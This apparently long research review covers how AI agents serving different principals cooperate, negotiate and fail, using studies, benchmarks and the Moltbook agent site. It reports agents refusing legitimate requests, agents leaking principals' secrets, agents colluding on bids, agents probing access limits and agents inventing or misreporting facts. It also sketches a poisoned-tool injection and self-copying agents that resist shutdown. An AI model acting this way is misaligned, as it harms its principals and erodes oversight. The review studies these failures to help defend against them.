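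The agents were Claude Code with Anthropic's models, Codex with OpenAI's, and Cursor with a Grok model. The first three columns below are from the study, and the last is an interpretation based on the scenario descriptions and published transcripts.

| Label in the study | Type of work | Scenarios | Whom the agents appear to act for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Legal documents | 224 | Mostly one client |
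| Cooperative | Customer records | 48 | One company |
| Cooperative | Risk management | 19 | One organisation |
| Cooperative | Data requests in a growing team | 83 | One company |
| Mixed | Software releases | 46 | Departments with different private instructions |
| Mixed | Security incidents | 10 | Departments with different private instructions |
| Competitive | Commerce | 32 | Buyers, sellers and marketplaces |
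| Competitive | Contract negotiation | 26 | A buyer and a seller |

Shekkizhar and colleagues treat every scenario as having separate principals. But in one legal transcript, the lead agent reports that it got its missing documents from two colleagues "both inside the client's matter team". If an agent's principal is whoever it acts for in the task at hand, those agents share a principal. The cooperative families make up 374 of the 488 scenarios, or about 77%, so most of the study seems to be about colleagues who can't open each other's files. Only the 58 competitive scenarios clearly involve independent parties.

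The researchers scored each run at three levels. Logs recorded what each agent did, an outcome score measured whether the final document, database entry or contract was correct, and a language model checked each agent's messages for misconduct, such as disclosing secrets or misrepresenting facts. The logs matter because an agent that says it can't access a file might be mistaken or lying, and its messages alone can't show which.

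The researchers derived 20 kinds of failure in four categories from these records. "Discovery and delegation" covers failures to find the right agent or give it the right job. "Grounding and consistency" covers mistaken beliefs about what the other side has, and records that should match but don't. "Verification" covers unchecked claims, and "conduct and fidelity" covers breaches of an agent's duty to its principal or of the rules of the setting. Software tagged simple events, such as a result filed before a reply arrived, and the researchers refined the tags until the categories stopped changing.

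### When agents contacted each other

Agents contacted each other mainly when the wording of the task pointed them to a colleague. In the legal scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assignment named the documents that the specialists held. Naming the documents prompted the lead agent to ask its colleagues. Without those names, it often asked nobody, even though it could list its colleagues at any time.

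In one zoning case, the only other agent held the excerpts of the local law that the lead needed. The lead never asked for them and wrote in its memo that they "were not furnished". The memo still scored 0.91 out of 1. Another lead, which was reviewing an employee handbook, saw no reason to pass privileged work to colleagues who hadn't requested it. That caution would be sensible with another firm's agent, but here it kept the lead from sharing work with its own team.

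Shekkizhar and colleagues sometimes overstate this finding by implying that agents never ask without being told to. In one of their own transcripts, however, a lead noticed that its assignment mentioned eight attached documents and that it had only four, so it asked a colleague for the others, although the assignment did not specify who held them.

The agents' habits may come partly from the software around the models. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are mainly programming tools, and their users have usually already given them the relevant files. Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that a task without hints can't separate the effect of a tool's built-in instructions from the model's judgment. Whatever the cause, the problem matters for protocols such as Agent2Agent, because a haulier's agent card is useful only if the shop's agent looks for a haulier.

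Lead agents often filed their work before a colleague had replied to their request, and they did so more often in larger teams. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also reports failures to share information, in a setting where agents lost nothing by sharing. To fix this, it tests a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information an agent passed on. The bonus helped identify models that could do the job but held back from cooperating. Some smaller models also did much better when they could no longer see how much the other agents were earning, perhaps because the comparison had made a shared job look like a contest.

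### Claims that nobody checked

No agent in the Salesforce study fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid calculations, but they accepted each other's claims about what a file or website contained.

In one scenario, a marketplace's agent had to decide what to do with a buyer's $428. The buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent gave a different tracking number and claimed that the parcel's destination matched the order, though the seller's record listed a different postcode. The marketplace's agent noticed that the tracking numbers differed and refused to pay the seller. But it accepted the claim about the destination, so it also refused to refund the buyer.

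The count of zero in more than 2,500 runs is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes runs in which checking was impossible. An agent can't fetch a document again when the only copy is in another agent's container. The study doesn't report the more useful figure, the share of cases in which an agent had both a reason to doubt a claim and a way to check it.

The same difficulty arises in some cases where an agent noticed a contradiction and failed to act. A shopper's agent wanted eight tents, and the shop's agent claimed to have only two on display, with more due in 18 days. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping board showed cartons of the same tent leaving the warehouse sooner. The shop's agent, which had 40 in stock, stuck to its claim, and the shopper's agent recorded that it had bought nothing. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this against the shopper's agent.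 It could perhaps have placed an order anyway or complained to its principal, but it had no power to make the shop sell.

The agents did check each other's work when the procedure required it. In one software release, an agent had to rebuild a trained model to match a reference, and a second agent compared the two numerically. The first attempt failed by a wide margin. The third and fourth rounds showed no difference, and the second agent approved the release. This supports the researchers' advice to build checks into the protocol, because the agents did not start them on their own.

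### What the outcome scores missed

In one negotiation, a software vendor had broken its reliability promises, and its agent had to agree on compensation with the client's agent. Both agents filed the same settlement, with $24,000 in credits and a new promise of 99.95% uptime. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, such as whether the amount was within the vendor's authority and above the client's minimum.

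Along the way, the vendor's agent refused a credit for one incident by explaining that a surge in the client's own traffic had caused the delay, although its brief told it to keep the causes of incidents private. The judge gave it 4 out of 10 for disclosure.

Higher scores seem to indicate worse behaviour, so that score of 4 looks like a moderate breach. In another negotiation, a seller's agent received a 9 after telling the buyer's agent the lowest price its principal would accept, $350,000. In a test of collusion, agents that colluded also received a 9, and agents that refused received a 1.

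It is also unsurprising that the settlement passed, because none of the ten checks covered confidentiality, which the researchers assessed separately. Still, a company that looked only at the contracts its agent signed would have found nothing wrong in either negotiation. The seller's agent revealed the $350,000 after the deal was done, so the leak could not change that price, but it could weaken the seller's position the next time the two companies negotiate.

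Separate principals also change which acts count as failures. Cemri and colleagues, who studied teams with one owner, listed withholding information from another agent as a failure, but withholding information is often part of an agent's job when it negotiates with a stranger.

In some runs of a simulated car market, the buyers' agents had a charter that encouraged them to compare notes and choose one buyer to close the deal. The Codex and Cursor agents went along with it, but the Claude agents refused, and one of them called the plan bid rigging. No agents colluded without the charter. In other scenarios, some agents looked for ways around technical limits on their access.

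### Whether contract talks are competitive

In 73 of 175 valid contract agreements (about 42%), the two sides filed matching contracts but missed possible joint gains, as they would if they agreed on $80 but forgot about next-day delivery.

Two other studies found that agents miss joint gains even more often, although they used different tasks and measures. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), only 0.7% of agreements were on the Pareto frontier, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. The loss was 19.5% when agents disclosed information honestly and 21.6% when they disclosed it strategically, a difference that could be chance, so deception was probably not the main cause. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the most successful model came within 5% of the frontier in 21.2% of its agreements, and many of those were lopsided.

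The 73 agreements also show that these talks were not "competitive" in the formal sense. If the buyer's and seller's interests had been opposed, there would have been no joint gains to miss, because every change that helped one side would have hurt the other. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of negotiating agents, calls a negotiation over one issue "constant-sum" if the parties' gains add up to the same total whatever they decide, and one over several issues "positive-sum" if some terms increase the total. Contract talks about price, length and service levels are usually positive-sum, so the parties' interests are mixed.

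Shekkizhar and colleagues use "competitive" for opposing goals and for settings such as auctions and escrow. The term fairly describes how the parties interact but is a poor guide to their interests. Even rival bidders share an interest in a low price, which is why collusion can be profitable.

Some of the scenarios labelled "mixed" look closer to opposed. In the security family, one agent has private instructions to hide which computer an attacker used, and another agent holds the evidence. The two have almost no room to bargain over whether the truth comes out.

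Recording the incentive relation for each issue would be more accurate. In the example sale, both sides want a sale, disagree about the price, and can trade a higher price for faster delivery. When a deal goes badly, someone who has labeled it "competitive" is likely to look for cheating and weak bargaining, but the larger loss may come from agents that never asked what the other side wanted.

### The missing control

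The Salesforce study has no control in which the same agents do the same tasks for one shared principal, so it can't show which failures result from having separate principals. Shekkizhar and colleagues varied the scenario, the way agents communicated, the software and the model, but not who owned the agents. Their closest comparison was in the growing-team scenarios, between a central coordinator and agents that messaged each other directly. Neither arrangement was consistently better, and the agents appear to have served one company in both.

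Instead, they compared their 20 failures with the 14 that Cemri and colleagues found in teams with one owner.

| Category | Also found with one owner | More acute version | Changed meaning | No equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grounding and consistency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verification | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Conduct and fidelity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

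The failure to re-check other agents' claims, one of the study's main findings, is among the five failures that also occur with one owner. Some of the seven with no equivalent don't depend on separate principals either, because they need only private files or a sealed-off container. For example, an agent working inside one company could also report a document as missing because it never asked the colleague who held it. Collusion most clearly requires separate principals, since two bidders with the same owner have nothing to collude about. The two failures that changed meaning, disclosing private information and following a private instruction against the evidence, also depend heavily on whom an agent serves.

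Researchers have run matched comparisons in related settings. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, gave agents 52 shopping tasks in nine simulated marketplaces. Each task had two versions with the same request, products and best choice. In one, the marketplace steered agents towards products it preferred, for example by ranking them higher or hiding part of their cost until late in the purchase. Agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without the steering and 17.3% with it. Only the steering differed, so it must have caused the drop. The conflicting interest belonged to the marketplace, which had no agent of its own.

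Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested one assistant that served several users, and also ran a version of their meeting task in which a single organiser spoke for everyone. The assistant succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often with the single organiser, although the participants' calendars were the same. This suggests that keeping track of several people is hard even when none of them wants to cheat.

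A similar test for the Salesforce scenarios would need four conditions, because the agents in the study have both separate interests and separate information. Agents would either share their files or keep them private, and would work for either one company or two. If agents failed to check claims equally often whether they worked for one company or two, those failures would be a general weakness of the models. If missed gains fell sharply once the agents could see each other's files, the main problem would be information, and better disclosure rules might help more than tougher negotiators.

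The researchers also ran Anthropic's models only in Claude Code, so they can't tell whether the refusals to collude came from the models or from the software around them. AI agents did much of the tagging, and people checked as much as they could, so some failures may have gone unnoticed. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept these limits and claim only to show which failures occur, not how often each happens in different configurations. The study works well as a checklist of failures, but it can't be used to estimate how much riskier it is to deal with another company's agent than with one's own.

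### Loyalty to one's own principal

Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend judging each agent against its own principal's instructions. Li and Shi (2026) had built a benchmark for this a few months earlier in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes, such as those over bills, for its customers.

The benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 test conversations. In each, the agent receives a brief with private facts and limits, then talks to a counterparty, played by another language model, that probes and pressures it. Li and Shi illustrate the dangers with an agent selling a used car. The owner is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000 and doesn't want the buyer to know that she is keen to sell. The agent leaks the secret $12,000 figure when asked for the lowest price. It then gives in to pressure, accepting $11,500 when the buyer threatens to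 leave, and weakens the owner's position by adding that she is "pretty motivated".

Two other failures are writing a document that contains the secret and mishandling a third person's confidential information. The last category tests for the opposite fault, refusing a reasonable request from the agent's own principal, such as a request to summarise the principal's notes. Without this category, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

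Measuring only joint gains would miss most of this. If the buyer in the $100 and $60 example learned the seller's cost, the price might fall from $80 to $61, but the total gain would still be $40. A leak mostly moves money from one principal to the other, while an agent that refuses to discuss anything can lose the sale.

Li and Shi tested 13 models, which fell into two groups with one model in between.

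| Group | Models | Overall failure rate | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Nine, including Claude Opus and Sonnet | 5.5–19.5% | 14% | 12% |
| In between | GLM-4.6 | 46.0% | Not reported by group | Not reported by group |
| Over-refusing | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B | 53.6–75.3% | 67% | 3% |

The models that failed most often were therefore the ones that kept secrets best. The researchers deliberately included many cooperative requests in the main set, which could have made cautious models look worse than they were. But the same split appeared on 24 new conversations across the six categories, where the over-refusing models refused legitimate requests 82% of the time.

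Adding loyalty rules to the instructions did not solve the problem. The rules required the agent, for instance, to treat the counterparty as an unverified stranger and to keep its offers strictly inside the principal's private limits. They cut one model's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but had no clear effect across the selective group. The over-refusing models got worse, and GPT-5 mini's failure rate rose from 44% to 76% in one set of runs.

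Li and Shi also tried several kinds of further training on small models. Each time, reducing leaks increased refusals, or the reverse, and they conclude that this trade-off is a structural limit. But some over-refusal may come from confusion about who is speaking. In a small test with the loyalty rules in place, the agent mistook its own principal for the counterparty in 9 of 12 conversations. Labeling each message with its sender cut the number to 3 and, according to Li and Shi, did not make leaks more likely. A protocol that reliably identifies the speaker could therefore reduce over-refusal.

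Like the Salesforce study, Li and Shi's benchmark doesn't include similar requests with no counterparty involved, and they acknowledge that the over-refusing models may simply be more cautious in general. Yang, Zhu and colleagues partly address this by re-running their tests of access to confidential information with only one user in the conversation. All four models they tried became more helpful to authorised users, by 39 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and between 3 and 9 points for the other three.

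Without the other users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected secrets better, while the other three models protected them worse. GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100% to 68%. The presence of other users therefore makes some models refuse requests they would otherwise grant, but it can also make models more careful with secrets.

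## Moltbook: a public site that anyone's agent could join

In Project Deal, Magentic Marketplace and the Salesforce study, a company or research team supplied every agent. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, let members of the public connect their own agents. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic boards, but only AI agents are supposed to write there, while people read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it and has said that AI wrote all of its code.

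### How an agent joined

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files and connect to messaging apps (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). Users typically gave their agent a simple personality and told it to join Moltbook.

An agent registered with the site and received a key that let it post. Its owner could link it to a human account, but according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) this was optional. Nobody at Moltbook decided case by case which agents to admit, so the site was an open system. The person who ran an agent at home was usually both its principal and its operator.

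The site's owner also had some influence over the agents, because every few hours a member agent downloaded a page from Moltbook and followed the instructions on it. Willison warned that this left the agents dependent on the site's owner and on nobody breaking into the site. The instructions also affected what agents wrote. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found the phrase "my human" in roughly 9% of messages from the first three and a half days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced this kind of wording to Moltbook's list of suggested topics, which included sharing "something you helped your human with today".

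In March 2026, Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator the month before. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Digital Today reported that, a few days after the purchase, new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents did. Moltbook can enforce that rule only if it knows who each agent's user is.

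### Counting agents and counting principals

The best evidence on who was behind the agents is Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. On 31 January, Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered that a badly configured database let anyone read and change nearly everything on the site, and post as any agent. Moltbook fixed the fault within hours of being told. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. News reports and Li repeat these figures, so the ratio rests on Wiz's first-hand inspection alone.

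The average is a poor estimate of how many agents a typical owner had. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had his own agent register a million accounts. If the total includes all of those, the other owners had about 29 agents each. The number of people is also uncertain, because some may never have linked their agents to themselves and others may have had several owner accounts.

By 5 February, the site reported more than 1.6 million agents. If Nagli's million were among them, a single principal controlled about 60% of the membership and could have won any vote that gave each agent one ballot. The number of agents in an open system is therefore a poor guide to the number of principals, unless somebody checks who is behind each agent.

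Most registered agents also never wrote anything. The table compares Moltbook's own totals with the counts of active accounts in Holtz, in Li and in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026).

| What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, end of January | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Human owners, end of January | About 17,000 | Wiz |
| Accounts that wrote something in the first 3.5 days | 6,159 | Holtz |
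| Accounts that wrote something in the first two weeks | 55,932 | Li |
| Active agents in a later, larger sample | About 185,000 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Registered agents, June | 2.9 million | Moltbook |
| "Human-verified" agents, June | About 207,000 | Moltbook |

### How much the agents replied to each other

Holtz collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The median time to a post's first comment was 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. About a third of messages were exact copies of others, and seven texts, some of them cryptocurrency advertisements, made up 16% of all messages.

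Holtz found that about 20% of the links between agents were reciprocal, while Li found 1.1%. Li counted only comments on another agent's posts and had collected only 11.6% of the comments made in the period, so many return comments were probably missing. Holtz's figure is therefore the better one for the first days. It is well below the 30–70% that Holtz cites for some human networks but close to the 20–30% that Li cites. The evidence that conversations were shallow is stronger, because Li also found that about 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment.

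Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main analysis, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, but accepts that there may have been several operators because the wording of the comments varied more than usual.

### Who wrote the posts

Some early posts drew worldwide attention because agents seemed to be founding a religion or declaring hostility to humanity. Li used the timing of accounts' posts to try to work out whether people were behind them. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by hand should post unevenly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, whereas gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours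 give more than 1.

Li could classify only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li took a score below 0.5 (15.3% of these accounts) to mean that an account was running on its own, and a score above 1 (54.8%) as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. None of the six most famous themes, including the religion and the hostile manifestos, started with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals.

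The method is better at detecting automation than at detecting people. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post irregularly because another agent mentioned it, its owner closed the laptop, or it checked the site and wrote nothing. Li had no accounts known to be human-run or automatic to test the scores against.

Li's main check on the method was the site's roughly 44-hour shutdown after the security failure, when every agent's key stopped working. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li says this is because people had to log their agents in again. But Li also says that many accounts in the following days were regular because scheduled agents did not need a new login. These explanations can't both be right, so the shutdown is weak support for the method.

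Scheduled posts also reflect human choices. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The same principal was usually behind a post, whether a person typed it or an agent composed it from those files. The exception was that the security failure made it possible for an impostor to use somebody else's agent. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle designed to be easy for AI and hard for people, but a person can have an AI solve it.

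### Whether harmful instructions spread

10a Labs, a security research company, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts wrote between 28 January and 13 February.

| Category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 81.72% |
| Manipulative, such as false urgency or demands for obedience | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal login details | 1.48% |
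| Harmful, but not sorted further | 0.22% |

Together, the harmful categories make up 18.28% of posts, but most of those are in the "manipulative" category, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The classifier and the human reviewers disagreed most often on that category. The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts in that category. Some of these posts urged agents to install untrusted add-ons or send their traffic through a stranger's server. They appeared among ordinary discussions of trading and software, where an agent looking for advice might read them.

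The number of harmful posts is also a poor measure of how many people wrote them. Two accounts, which 10a Labs thinks had one operator, published 7,179 posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in one minute. These posts were about a sixth of all the harmful posts in the study. The largest group of malicious posts, a trading scam, also came from two accounts.

10a Labs measured how much harmful material agents could have encountered, but not whether any agent acted on it. The study therefore can't show whether harmful instructions spread from agent to agent. To find out, researchers would need records from the owners' computers, or their own test agents reading the site in a sealed environment.

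### Leaving and coming back under a new name

Punishing misconduct is difficult in an open system with free accounts, a problem older than language models. If Moltbook banned an account for running a scam, its owner could register another in seconds and start again with a clean record. Fines fail too, because the owner can abandon the fined account.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes a remedy in which newcomers must earn the right to post. Each post costs one token. A volunteer may check a post before it appears, and earns tokens only by finding that it breaks the rules. If one post in five breaks the rules, finding one earns five tokens, so a check earns one token on average. The tokens come from other members, so the total stays constant.

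New members start with no tokens. If each newcomer got two, an agent could post twice, leave, and return under a new name to post twice more, without ever checking anyone's work. Instead, a newcomer has to earn a token by checking others' posts or wait to receive one at random from another member who posts. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed stable, so the system did not run short of volunteers or of agents with tokens to spend. The design assumes that members can establish objectively whether a post breaks the rules. That would be harder when judging whether a post is manipulative than when judging whether it contains a copied photograph.

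This remedy is much less effective against a Sybil attack, in which one party holds many identities. If one person controlled half of the volunteers, that person would check about half of their own posts and could approve all of those. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which analyses similar token systems, suggests that even a modest cost for each extra identity will often deter people from creating them. When Wiz inspected Moltbook, an extra identity cost almost nothing, and there was no limit on how fast anyone could register.

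Ratings don't solve the problem if people can use fake identities to write them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a public registry where users can rate AI agents. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this with other accounts. When the researchers removed the ratings that appeared to come from coordinated fake accounts, many agents had no ratings left.

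*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing ratings on payments instead. A seller's rating depends on payments that connect it to buyers whom the person looking already trusts, so a thousand new accounts that only pay each other have no effect on it. The researchers used records of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, to simulate attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost the attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent. This was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends sellers used by similar buyers. Real attackers might find cheaper methods than the simulated ones.

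Reid and colleagues suggest a more direct solution, in which each person gets at most one basic credential and every agent is tied to a credential. A person could still run a hundred agents, but others could see that they all had the same principal.

All of these remedies make entry slower or more expensive for honest newcomers too, though a site that used them could still be open.

### Open entry with little at stake

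Agents on Moltbook mostly had no duties to one another. They talked, voted and advertised, but rarely had to deliver goods, finish a job or pay a bill. Some owners did have money at stake, as the cryptocurrency promotions show, and an agent that gave away its login details could have done its owner serious harm. Still, Moltbook is useful because it shows the effects of open entry almost in isolation. Inflated membership, impersonation and floods of posts all appeared within days, without any bargaining or delegation between the principals.

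Moltbook can't show how independent owners' agents behave when they depend on each other, as the travel firm's agent depends on the wholesaler's. It also reveals little about whether the owners' interests agreed. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see the instructions behind the posts well enough to tell whether the agents had lasting goals that differed.

Most of the detailed evidence also comes from the site's first two weeks, when it was a novelty with weak security and many visitors were testing what they could get away with. A marketplace with equally loose entry rules would give dishonest owners more to gain and honest ones more reason to check whom they were dealing with, but the evidence from Moltbook can't show which effect would be stronger.

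## Australia's three tiers of governance for multi-agent systems

In August 2026, the Australian government published a framework for organisations whose agents may have to deal with someone else's. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The department's earlier Gradient study, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), looked at several agents inside a single environment. The new framework also covers agents that belong to different organisations.

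### Three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Governance means the arrangements through which a principal directs and limits its agents and stays accountable for them. The least governed interaction therefore determines the tier. If nine of a company's agents talk only to each other and a tenth takes messages from strangers, the whole system belongs in the lowest tier.

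| Tier | What binds the agents | Basis of trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation deploys every agent and sets the rules | Common ownership | A company's team of coding agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept one set of rules | A mediator | A marketplace with terms for sellers' agents |
| Open environments | No shared authority, though some participants may adopt common standards | Verification, or none | An agent that uses a tool from a public directory |

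In federated governance, the mediator can be either a company, such as a marketplace operator, or a set of rules that the participants wrote together. How closely the participants' interests align also varies. In a 2025 trial, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Retailers with pricing agents on Amazon also accept common rules, but they compete for the same customers.

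An "open environment" is narrower than an open system in the sense used so far. A marketplace that admits any seller who accepts its terms is an open system, but Reid and colleagues would class it as federated because the terms bind everyone who enters. Moltbook is difficult to place because its operator had power over the whole site but almost no control over who joined. Reid and colleagues use it to illustrate failures in both the federated and open tiers.

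### One failure at each tier

The example for singular governance comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the contacts, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each lost more than eight hours before a human ended the search.

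The error spread because the agents trusted their shared files and never checked the claim against anything outside them. The operator of the Village could have fixed this alone by labelling each file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have shown that Claude Sonnet had made the file itself. The operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. Reid and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different companies so that they don't share blind spots, but this group was already mixed.

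Under federated governance, agents can collude on prices without exchanging messages. Suppose several retailers sell the same goods in a marketplace that forbids price fixing, and each tells its agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns that competitors match any price cut and often follow a price rise. The agents all stop undercutting each other, and shoppers end up paying well above the competitive price.

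The retailers profit from this failure, so they have little reason to correct it. Reid and colleagues therefore give that job to the marketplace. It can require every seller to monitor its agent's written reasoning, and it can look for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. Written reasoning doesn't always match what a model acts on, so the price data may be better evidence. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also gain from higher prices, which would give a competition regulator more reason to act.

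In open environments, harm can spread between organisations that have never dealt with each other. Many agents use the same public tools, such as a translation service or a market data feed. An attacker could submit a routine-looking update to one of these tools. The tool would still return correct data, but with a hidden instruction to send the agent's working notes to a stranger. An agent that summarises the result for a business partner's agent could pass the instruction on. This scenario is hypothetical, but Reid and colleagues cite tests in which poisoned tool descriptions were highly effective against language-model agents.

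Each organisation can protect only its own agents, mainly by having them treat a tool's output as data and never as instructions. The tool's publisher can sign its releases, and the directory can withdraw a bad tool, but nobody can require either to do so. A signature doesn't help if the publisher accepted the attacker's update, because the poisoned version would then carry a valid signature.

Reid and colleagues see two ways for an organisation to operate an agent among strangers. It can restrict the agent to a narrow task and a few tools, which suits a customer service desk. Or it can let a more capable agent deal mainly with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. They call this polycentric governance because several independent authorities share the work. Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites had a similar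 problem until the non-profit Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing free security certificates. No organisation has the funding and standing to do the same for agents.

### Four practices that get harder

The framework traces four practices across its three tiers. Attribution identifies which agent and which principal caused an outcome. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with a principal's permission. Oversight lets the responsible people see what agents are doing and step in. Evaluation tests whether the agents are fit for purpose, before and during use.

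| Practice | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One organisation can log every step, though the decisive one may be hard to find | Each organisation holds part of the record, so they need shared identities and logs that nobody can secretly alter | Nobody can issue identities to all agents, so an offender can return under a new name |
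| Authorisation | An agent may carry out a request from another agent that had no right to make it | An agent may commit its organisation to a deal that it can't cancel alone | An agent that can copy itself and obtain computing power may keep running after its owner tries to stop it |
| Oversight | Agents may act faster than people can review | No participant sees patterns that span all the organisations | Agents may drift into a shorthand that people can't read |
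| Evaluation | The organisation can test all its agents together | Organisations need joint tests, because none can copy the others' agents | Tests go out of date as the other agents change |

One of the framework's invented cases shows why authorisation gets harder between organisations. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

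If both agents had belonged to one company, a manager could have cancelled the order. Here the seller may already have shipped the hardware, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented the mistake by making its agent check the limit again before committing. The marketplace could also require both agents to confirm the terms and then allow a cooling-off period. A signed payment mandate would not have been enough, because AP2 would still have approved the purchase unless the $20,000 mandate had expired or the buyer had revoked it.

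Better records help with attribution only up to a point. Each company can sign the log of its own agents' actions, but as with InterSAGE's credentials, the signature shows only who vouches for the log, not that it is true. Some harms, such as the matched prices, also have no decisive step, because they come from many actions that each looked reasonable.

Evaluation has a similar limit. One success proves that an agent can do something, but repeated failures don't rule out that it is holding back. This matters most with a stranger's agent, whose owner may want to hide what it can do. Test results also become less reliable over time. A booking agent might do well in a marketplace with a few rivals and badly six months later, when dozens of agents compete for the same tables.

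The entries for open environments are the most speculative. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that agents have not yet reshaped shared infrastructure at scale, and place self-copying agents at the edge of what a deploying organisation can control.

### Trust from rules and trust from a track record

Researchers were working on trust between independently owned agents long before language models. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, presented a model called FIRE. They defined an open system as one whose agents can freely join and leave and also have different owners, which combines changing membership with independent ownership. FIRE estimates how well another agent will perform from four sources:

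- **Interaction trust** comes from the judging agent's own past dealings with the other agent.
- **Role-based trust** comes from rules that the judging agent's owner sets, for example to expect complete honesty from agents with the same owner.
- **Witness reputation** comes from the ratings of agents that have dealt with the other agent before.
- **Certified reputation** comes from signed ratings that the other agent collects and presents itself, like a job applicant's references.

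Each rating *v* lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight *w*. The trust value from one source is the weighted average

*T* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ)/(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

By default, a new rating has a weight of 1, and the weight halves every five rounds. Suppose a furniture shop rated a haulier 0.8 today and −0.4 five rounds ago. The shop's interaction trust in the haulier is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4))/1.5 = 0.4. FIRE also gives this value a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the number, recency and consistency of the ratings. In this example, the reliability is about 0.47.

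FIRE then averages the sources, weighting each by its reliability and by a fixed importance. The default importance is 2 for interaction trust and for role-based trust, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. If the haulier presents references that average 0.9 with a reliability of 0.9, the shop's combined trust is

(2 × 0.47 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9)/(2 × 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56

The references raise the haulier's score from 0.4 to 0.56. That is probably too generous, because the haulier chose which references to show. Huynh and colleagues gave references the lowest importance because they expected this.

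References were still very useful in their simulations, in which a service could be worth anything from −10 to 10 to the customer. Agents that used references as well as witnesses and their own experience gained about 6 per purchase by their eighth purchase, while agents without references gained only 2.57 by their tenth. However, the simulations assumed that all agents gave honest ratings, which Huynh and colleagues called unrealistic for an open system, so the results show that FIRE finds good providers quickly when nobody lies. Huynh's doctoral thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, later added a way to judge the credibility of those who report ratings.

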